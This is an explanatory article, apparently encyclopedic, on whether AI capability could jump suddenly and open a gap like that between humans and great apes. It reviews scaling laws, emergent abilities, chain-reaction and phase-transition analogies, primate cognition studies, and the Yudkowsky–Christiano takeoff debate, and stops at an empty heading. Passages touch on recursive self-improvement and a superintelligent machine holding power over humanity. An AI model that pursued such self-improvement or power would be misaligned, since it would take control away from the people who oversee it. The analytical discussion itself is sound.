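# Sudden jumps in AI capability and the prospect of an intelligence gap like that between humans and great apes

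## The claim and the terms it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved for many years along curves that researchers can plot and, within limits, extend. Some researchers expect those curves to stop being a good guide because they think AI systems will at some point gain a great deal of ability in a short time. The gap in intelligence between AI and people would then be as large as the gap between people and chimpanzees or the other great apes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two well-known proponents, make the case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that the obvious difference is the human brain's size, which is three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, yet humans,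 unlike chimpanzees, have gone to the moon. If a modest amount of extra brain made that difference, something similar could probably happen with AI.

The claim combines two predictions. The first is that AI ability will rise suddenly (a jump), and the second is that the distance between AI and people will become as large as the distance between people and great apes (a gap). Either could happen without the other. If a new training method took translation programs from a beginner's level to a good professional's in a few months, and they then stopped improving, that would be a jump without a gap. If some measure of ability instead grew by 30% every year, it would reach about 2,600 times its starting value after 30 years, so a very large gap could open without a jump.

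Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. Their book warns about superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and they write that the warning does not depend on a fast rise. Speed matters to them because it would leave little time to react. A sudden gain on a test is therefore evidence about jumps, but little evidence of how far AI could eventually go. The distance between humans and apes helps in judging how large a gap is possible, and bears only indirectly on speed.

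### Loss, training compute and scaling laws

Most of the measurements in this debate come from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, averaged over many words. The loss on a single word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

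Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model of 2020 with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, model size or the amount of data grows. In its simplest form, for compute C, it is a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^b

Here C₀ and b are constants that researchers estimate from a series of smaller models. Early fits for language models put b at about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains, and after seven such increases the loss is at 45% of its starting value. Many later formulas add a constant for the error that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The formula gives a smooth curve with no jumps, and Wei, Tay and colleagues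 (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Emergent abilities and discontinuities

Scores on particular tasks are less orderly. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until accuracy rose sharply above chance at about 2 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and named them emergent abilities, which they define in brief as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that this definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though both are plainly part of what the paper means. The fuller definition therefore adds that nobody could have foreseen the ability by extending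 the smaller models' scores. Researchers dispute whether many abilities meet this definition, because a different way of scoring can turn a sharp rise into a smooth one.

A discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure of progress far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals. If a measure has doubled every year and a new system reaches eight times the trend level for that date, the discontinuity is three years.

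Emergence is a jump in ability across model sizes, and it does not imply a discontinuity, which is a jump over time. If developers enlarge their models in small steps over several years, an ability that rises steeply with compute can still rise gradually over time. Whether progress counts as discontinuous also depends on the measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so an agent that fits this trend is not a discontinuity on this measure, however impressive its work.

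### Chain reactions and threshold effects

A cause that changes smoothly can have abrupt results, as in the standard example of nuclear fission. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. After 100 generations, the number of neutrons falls to 37% of its starting value if k is 0.99 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and grows to 2.7 times that value if k is 1.01. After 1,000 generations, it is about 0.00004 times the starting value in the first case and 21,000 times in the second.

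A small change in the amount or arrangement of the uranium moves k smoothly past 1, and the reaction runs away instead of dying out, even though individual neutrons behave the same on both sides of that value. This is a threshold effect, a large change in outcome from a small, smooth change in an input as it passes a critical value.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the first nuclear reactor as his example. In Chicago in 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked graphite and uranium in layers. Fermi correctly calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. With a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have faded.

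It is unclear how much this establishes about AI. Fermi knew from theory which layer to watch. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay objected that Yudkowsky had offered no comparable model of AI, so the story made a sudden rise plausible but did not quantify it. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because every uranium atom splits in much the same way, while an AI that improves itself has to find a new improvement each time. In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply the missing theory either, and write that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie or how close present systems are to them.

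### Phase transitions, strict and loose

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale state at a critical value of some quantity. Iron, for example, loses its permanent magnetism when its temperature passes about 770 °C. Temperature is the control variable here, and magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that indicates the new state. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note that the order parameter also follows a power law near the critical value. They object to how AI researchers borrow these terms. To a physicist, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. This definition does not require abruptness, and a steep rise in test scores does not meet it.

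Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" loosely, for a dramatic change in overall behaviour that smaller systems would not have revealed. The work they cite for the term is a good deal stricter. In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, predicted that large AI systems would undergo phase transitions, and they derived where these would fall. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, works through their simplest model. Each step of a computation triggers on average z further steps, each of those triggers z more, and so on. The average total is 1 + z + z² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1 and grows without limit once z reaches 1. Real computations are finite, so the sum stops somewhere, and the place where it stops makes a great difference:

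| Further steps per step (z) | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 generations | Total with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 101 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 152,000 | infinite |

The same change in z raises the total gradually in the small system but explosively in the larger one, which is why Huberman and Hogg warned that experiments on small systems could mislead.

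The model applies directly to search, at that time a central method of AI. A search program might face ten options at every step and use a rule of thumb to discard bad ones. If the rule discards 91% of them, each wrong option leads on average to 0.9 further wrong options. If it discards 89%, each leads to 1.1. In a search 100 steps deep, a wrong turn then wastes an average of about 10 steps with the better rule and about 152,000 with the other, so a difference of two percentage points can decide whether the program is practical or useless.

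Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, tested the theory on a related method, in which activity flows from one node of a network to the nodes linked to it. They built random networks of 100 nodes and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. The theory predicted a transition at 50 links. The share of active nodes rose smoothly through that point, as they expected for so small a network, but the relative fluctuations between trials peaked close to it. In two further experiments, they varied the flow of activity between nodes against its rate of decay. Total activity rose sharply where the flow began to exceed the decay, as the theory predicted.

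This is evidence that AI methods can have sharp thresholds and that a good theory can predict where they occur. But it is limited to 100-node networks and two particular methods, and it doesn't indicate how far a machine might surpass a person. No one has similarly derived when a given ability will appear in today's language models.

### Jumps in inputs, abilities and effects

Anyone who predicts a jump has to name what jumps. It may be an input, such as training compute, money or algorithm quality; a measured ability, such as a test score or a time horizon; or an effect on the world, such as the pace of economic growth.

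These need not move together. In the three-digit sums, the score rose abruptly while compute increased steadily. Even an ability that grows smoothly with size could look like a jump from one release to the next if the models differ greatly in size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. A high score may also change little outside the laboratory, and CSET warns that predicting real-world impact from test results may be harder than predicting the results themselves.

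An AI capability can exist long before it affects society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes society. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take that long, since software spreads quickly. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

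Takeoff is the period in which AI's abilities go from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would involve both the sudden jump and the intelligence gap, while a slow one would produce only the gap. Some industry leaders now speak as if takeoff had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a word for the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own development. The same article notes that people still choose the research goals and check the results, and that even explosive progress in the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

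### Where the idea came from

The comparison with a chain reaction is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed his imitation game, likened an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them gives rise to less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He called this a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

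In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for large gains in machine intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far ahead of people, so it assumes a gap and describes how it would widen. It doesn't establish how quickly this would happen, because each improvement might make the next one easier or harder to find. The question of speed has since become practical, as AI systems take on more of the work of AI research.

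Yudkowsky introduced the comparison with apes in his 2008 essay, where he called human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains, although only a few million years separate the two lineages. He guessed that evolution had kept a constant pace but set off a cascade, in which better modelling of other minds led to language, language to politics, and politics to stronger selection for wit. From a distance, the result looks like a leap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a wider audience and used it to make a different point. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of his *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on a machine. This point is about power, and it would hold whether the machine arrived suddenly or gradually.

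Both men took for granted that humans are far ahead of other apes, but the source of the lead is not obvious. Yudkowsky's 2013 outline of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* listed as an open problem how much of the lead comes from individual humans being cleverer than individual chimpanzees. The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent, and without which a person would not get to the moon.

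## How far human abilities exceed those of other great apes

### Brain size and neurons

The human brain takes up about 1,350 cubic centimetres, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a review of brain technology. A chimpanzee's takes up roughly 400. The ratio is also about three to one for neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, a review of the genetics of brain evolution, gives about 86 billion for humans and estimates 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees.

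The commonly cited human neuron count is uncertain. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the studies behind it and found estimates ranging from 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee figure is right, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

Many of these figures come from a method that the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. They turn brain tissue into a uniform liquid with free-floating cell nuclei, then count the nuclei in small samples. Using this method, Herculano-Houzel's group found that the relationship between brain size and neuron count differs between orders of mammals. In rodents, neurons get larger as their number rises, so a big rodent brain has fewer neurons than its size suggests. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so brain mass rises roughly in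 step with neuron count.

The human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from the same group, reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the usual primate ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer) to neurons elsewhere. Only the total number of neurons stands out. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which reviews this work, calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

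The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, may be an exception. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) think more recent evidence shows that the human prefrontal cortex grew mainly in quantity, continuing a trend that began in an ancestor shared with other apes.

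Having many neurons does not guarantee humanlike ability. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a person's. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, compares three studies of the human cortex with average counts of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many as others. Even if measurement error explains part of that variation, ability evidently does not rise in simple proportion to the number of neurons.

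### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Esther Herrmann and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig hypothesized that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that most other human abilities develop through these skills. If this cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, young children should be ahead of apes on social tasks before they are ahead on physical ones. If a larger brain simply does everything better, humans should instead lead other apes by a similar margin on every kind of task.

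In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. The physical tasks involved finding hidden food, comparing quantities and understanding simple causes. In the social tasks, the participants had to copy a solution, follow a person's gaze or work out what someone was trying to do. Each participant took three to five hours to finish, spread over several days.

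| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward as containers swap places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
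| Understanding cues to a hidden reward | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, though one task accounts for roughly half of the children's social lead. That task, copying a demonstrated solution, made up a third of the social score but had only three trials. In one trial, the experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with food or a toy inside. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube or tried to pull the contents out. Without this task, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees 49%, which is still a clear lead. Herrmann and colleagues also allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children did better on the three physical tasks that required a judgement about causes.

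The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and some were fully grown, while the children were toddlers with most of their mental development ahead of them. The news release *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) explains that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, so the equal scores partly reflect the study's design. This does little harm to the comparison between social and physical skills, which was the purpose of the study. But the study cannot show how far an adult human is ahead of an adult chimpanzee, and it is not evidence that the two have similar physical reasoning.

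Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also performed similarly to apes on comparable tests. Either monkeys, ravens and apes are closer in ability than most people suppose, or the tasks are too coarse to separate them. If the tasks are too coarse, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are even weaker evidence that their abilities are similar.

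### Memory for the order of events

Some researchers have looked for a more basic difference, in how animals store what they perceive. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collects 108 experiments on whether animals of 14 bird and mammal species can tell sequences apart. An animal might, for example, get food for responding to a red light followed by a green one, but not to green followed by red. Rats learn to distinguish two single stimuli in 10 to 50 trials but can need thousands to distinguish two sequences. When Ghirlanda and colleagues repeated a pigeon experiment with people, they passed 95% accuracy within 25 trials per sequence, whereas the pigeons had needed 1,000 to reach 85%.

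They explain the animals' mistakes with a simple model. Each stimulus leaves a trace, m, in memory, with a strength between 0 and 1. While the stimulus is present, the trace grows at the rate r₁(1 − m), and once it has gone the trace fades at the rate r₂m. The animal remembers only how strong each trace is at the end, and two sequences are hard to tell apart if they leave similar traces. As an illustration, suppose that one second of a light raises its trace from 0 to 0.8, and that one second without it reduces the trace to 30% of its former strength. Four sequences of two lights, A and B, then leave these traces:

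| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from "A then B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B then B | 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| B then A | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| A then A | 0.96 | 0 | 1.08 |

An animal with such a memory should confuse "A then B" most with "B then B" and least with "A then A", and real animals show the same order of difficulty. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were off by 5.9% on average. People learn all the distinctions about equally fast, as if they stored the order of A and B directly.

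None of the 14 species was a great ape, so *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) tested four bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. The bonobos had to press one button after "A then B" and another after any other pair. After an average of 2,370 trials, they were still near chance, with 46% to 52% correct depending on the sequence. Five students learned the task in about 22 trials. One bonobo, Kanzi, scored 61% to 63% over the whole experiment, but he could have done so without any memory for order. The program repeated a sequence after every error until the bonobo got it right, so an animal that guessed and then switched buttons after each mistake would score 67%.

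Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that such tasks are unfair to animals, because nothing about blue followed by yellow suggests pressing a button on the left. People readily guess that the order matters after a lifetime of spelling, counting and melodies. Reindl and colleagues therefore built a task in which the order has a physical effect. An experimenter drops a ball of paper towel and a piece of food into an upright tube. If the towel goes in first, it blocks the tube and the food stays within reach, but if the food goes in first, it falls through and is lost. The ape sees the two actions but not the inside of the tube, and then points either to the tube or to a box with a less attractive reward.

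Three of the 13 chimpanzees completed the planned 300 test trials, and none had mastered the task by then. One of them, Masindi, succeeded after 324 trials, far fewer than the bonobos had been given without success. The team also ran a version in which the food came from a separate box, so that the order of the actions had no physical connection with the reward. No chimpanzee finished that version, so the study cannot show that the causal set-up helped Masindi. Children found the task difficult without the causal set-up until the age of 10 or 11, which suggests that adults' ease with arbitrary sequences depends partly on years of practice in a culture full of them.

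In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, a response published in November 2025, Lind, Wartel and colleagues argue that a single late success among 13 chimpanzees is what they would expect from their theory. Their argument is reasonable, because fading memory traces can also distinguish the two orders given enough training. The hypothesis that only humans store order faithfully has not been refuted so far, but the evidence comes from a small number of apes. It is still unknown how much of the human advantage is inborn.

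One famous result seems to show a chimpanzee outperforming people on a memory task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) flashed numerals on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares, which the participant had to touch in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about two thirds of a second, students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu both got about 80% right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

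Ayumu, however, had practised the task over many sessions, and the students had not practised. After practice, two people matched Ayumu's accuracy (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), and two students trained by Cook and Wilson (2010) did substantially better than Ayumu. The numerals also appeared all at once, so the task did not test memory for the order of events. On other memory tests, chimpanzees usually do much worse than people. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite experiments with the card game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. Chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people managed twelve.

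### A difference of kind or of degree

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject Charles Darwin's 1871 claim that the minds of humans and other animals differ in degree and not in kind. They accept that animals learn a great deal about how things look and which events follow which, but think only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a small child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

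Some animals pass tests that seem to require a concept of sameness. In one, the animal sees two objects and then chooses between a matching pair and a mismatched pair. It must choose the matching pair if the first two objects were identical and the mismatched pair if they were different. Chimpanzees, orangutans and baboons have all passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues object that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness by judging how varied each display looks. A standard measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 bits for any number of identical pictures and log₂ n bits for n different ones. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different pictures have only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. An animal that relies on variety should therefore do worse with small displays. As predicted, when another team reduced the display from 16 pictures to two,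 their baboons fell to chance when the pictures differed but did as well as before when the pictures were the same, while people did well throughout.

Penn and colleagues believe that this difference affects nearly all of human thought, including language, tool use and the understanding of other minds, and that it is too deep for language or culture to explain. The biologist Deric Bownds (2008) noted in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* that most of the published replies opposed them. The psychologist Edward Wasserman (2008) suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that animals may lack the experiences that prepare children for relational thinking, and might do better if researchers supplied them. Gary Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, agreed that animals fail such tests but asked whether learned symbols, such as words, produce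 the difference.

In another reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), Thomas Suddendorf attributed the apparent break to extinction. *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and other close relatives of modern humans have died out, and if they were still alive, there might be a series of intermediate minds. A wide gap between two living species is therefore compatible with slow, steady evolution. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so their case concerns the size and nature of the difference rather than how quickly it arose.

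Cantlon and Piantadosi make the fullest recent case for a difference of degree. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They argue that humans have much more of it than other primates, and that no special faculty for language, social understanding or relational reasoning is needed to explain the other differences. They point out that chimpanzees that have learned a symbol for "same" or "different" do better at comparing relations, which would be unexpected if chimpanzees had no faculty for relational reasoning.

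Humans learn faster than monkeys and chimpanzees even on tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life. In one such task, the subject must find the odd one out among three wooden objects to get food. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took an average of 203, and six-year-olds took 96. People can also learn to recognise more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

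Cantlon and Piantadosi then explain how a difference of degree can become one of kind. To notice that the sequence ABAB repeats, a learner has to hold four items in mind. With room for only three, it would see ABA and then BAB, and would have nothing to generalise from. They checked this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that produces a sequence. For very short sequences, the shortest rule was never shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could do no better than memorise them. Patterns became detectable only when the model could hold more than four or five items. This is a threshold effect, because a little more memory lets the learner find rules it could not have found before, however long it trained.

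The model shows that such a threshold is possible, but not that human evolution crossed one. The theory must also explain why a brain with three times as many neurons learns the odd-one-out task about eleven times as fast. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that capacity grows exponentially with the density of neurons, but this remains a conjecture. The children in these comparisons had already spent years among people who talked to them, showed them things and set them puzzles, so their speed does not measure innate ability alone.

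The theory offers an explanation for Herrmann's results. Learning by watching is harder than learning by trial and error because the learner cannot choose the pace or repeat a step, so a species with more capacity would pull ahead first in social learning. The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Penn and colleagues describe the human advantage partly as one of degree, in that human minds come closer than animal minds to a system that manipulates symbols, while Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that the results differ in kind. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, reviewed the field and concluded that no single trait unique to humans accounts for the difference.

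### What one person can do and what a culture can do

All of these experiments compare individuals, so they leave out most of what cumulative culture adds. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes mainly from sharing information within communities and across generations. In his book *The Secret of Our Success*, he describes European explorers who died because they lacked local knowledge of food and equipment, in places where the local people lived well. He also describes isolated groups that became too small to preserve their skills and lost the ability to make boats and other complex tools.

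Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, and Hannes Rakoczy have argued that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not differ very much from other great apes in cognitive skills. Penn and colleagues disagree because they think the human difference is deeper than culture. No one can ethically raise a child alone to find out. The faster learning of young children and the bonobos' long failure with sequences suggest that Tomasello and Rakoczy go too far, but both comparisons involve people who grew up in a culture.

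Apes have traditions of their own. *Majority-Biased Transmission in Chimpanzees and Human Children, but Not Orangutans* (Haun, Rekers and Tomasello, 2012) found that chimpanzees and children tended to copy what most others did, while orangutans did not. It is harder to establish whether any nonhuman animal's culture is cumulative. One requirement is that individuals can learn from others what they could not have invented themselves, and for a long time many researchers doubted that any nonhuman animal could do this.

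Two experiments published in 2024 suggest that other animals can also learn skills from each other that they don't work out alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that released food after a series of steps. In three months, no chimpanzee worked out how to open it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill after seeing it done. Alice Bridges and colleagues obtained a similar result with bumblebees and a two-step box. Both experiments show a skill passing from a trained animal to others, but not animals improving a skill over generations, which is how humans got from stone tools to spacecraft. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in the same year that human culture is unusual because people can add to it without apparent limit, rather than because it accumulates at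 all.

Today's enormous difference in power between humans and other great apes is recent, and came long after the human brain had reached its full size. *Homo sapiens* appeared 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, but farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. Humans therefore lived without farming for at least 94% of their history, and without modern science for more than 99.8% of it. The writer David Chapman, quoted in an online forum discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He is criticising the assumption that greater intelligence, in a machine for instance, must bring greater power. A contributor to the discussion objects that early humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other methods of preparing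 food that they learned from one another. The objection is fair, since people with stone tools and no farms reached Australia and the Arctic, while wild chimpanzees have never lived outside Africa.

*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of signs that hunter-gatherers made in Central Europe more than 40,000 years ago. By the paper's statistical measures, these sequences could carry about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the system of signs that preceded writing in Mesopotamia, though clearly less than its later stages. If that is right, people had the mental capacity for such a system some 35,000 years before anyone developed one into writing, but lacked a society with a use for it.

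A rival explanation for the delay is that full language emerged long after *Homo sapiens* did, between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as *Is Reduced Visual Processing the Price of Language?* proposes. Individual minds would then have changed more recently than their anatomy suggests, leaving less of a delay to explain. The dating rests on indirect signs, such as a shift from realistic to symbolic cave art. Even so, these signs appear about 28,000 years before the first farms, and human brains shrank in that time.

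## Whether the rise of humans predicts a jump in AI

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about seven million years ago, so whatever put humans ahead took little time by evolutionary standards. It also left the brain much as it was. Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and apes is the most common example in debates about the speed of takeoff, and most replies accept the facts about apes but deny that they apply to AI.

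### The argument in steps

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the human brain is about three times as large.
2. Natural selection works slowly, so it can have made only a limited number of genetic changes in seven million years.
3. Humans can nevertheless do far more than chimpanzees, even in fields such as nuclear physics that played no part in their evolution.
4. A small change to a mind can therefore bring a very large and general gain in ability.
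5. AI developers may come across such a change, and AI ability would then rise suddenly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a written exchange. Yudkowsky relied most on the generality of human ability. Evolution selected people for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear power plant, with some added mental techniques but no new brain parts. He concluded that among the possible designs for a mind there are places where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

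This would have been hard to predict from earlier evolution. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with unremarkable results. The next increase of similar size led to mathematics and spaceships. Alexander also notes that seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million since animal life diversified in the Cambrian period, and that 1.4% of the history of AI research is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, but it shows how quickly humans emerged.

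AI systems also grow much faster than brains did. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. At that rate, the number of parameters tripled every seven or eight months. If tripling in size can take a mind past a threshold, AI has already had several opportunities to cross one and will have more. But nobody knows what increase in a model's size would correspond to the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's, because parameters are not equivalent to neurons.

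Yudkowsky and Soares treat size as only one possible cause. They also suggest that several abilities each had to become good enough before the combination worked. Suppose that a job requires ten abilities, and that an AI has a 99% chance of success with nine of them but only 10% with the last. If the chances are independent, it finishes the job about 9% of the time. Raising only the last ability to 99% increases this to about 90%. They mention long-term memory as an ability that might be holding AI back in this way.

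### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) replied in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees were never under much pressure to become good at technology, science or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have been available for a long time without spreading. Evolution does not select for future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, whereas the benefits of culture go largely to groups and later generations. Once our ancestors' circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, evolution could quickly make improvements that had long been possible.

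On this account, the sudden jump was in abilities that evolution had mostly not selected for, while short-run reproductive success, which it was optimising, never jumped. AI developers, by contrast, optimise for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would not have seen such a jump.

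Christiano can therefore accept that a small change made an enormous difference to our ancestors. He denies only that this predicts a similar jump in AI, because he expects developers who are looking for such changes to find them early, while the systems are still weak and the gains small.

He also limits how much the leap should raise the odds that intelligence is prone to jumps. Let p be the chance that evolution would produce a leap for the reason he gives, even if ability normally improves smoothly with better design. The leap is then at most 1/p times as likely if intelligence is prone to jumps as if it is not, so observing it can multiply the odds by at most 1/p. Someone who starts at 20%, or odds of one to four, should go no higher than 33% if p is one half, or 71% if p is one tenth.

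Neither man put a number on p, but a large part of their disagreement is over its value. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few contrary observations often deserve a low prior probability. He also complained that Christiano had shown only that AI might differ from evolution. He wanted an account of how ability grew with effort in our ancestors, and of how that relationship would change for machines. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's side, since the human example does not show how ability would grow with effort in AI either.

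### A test using world output

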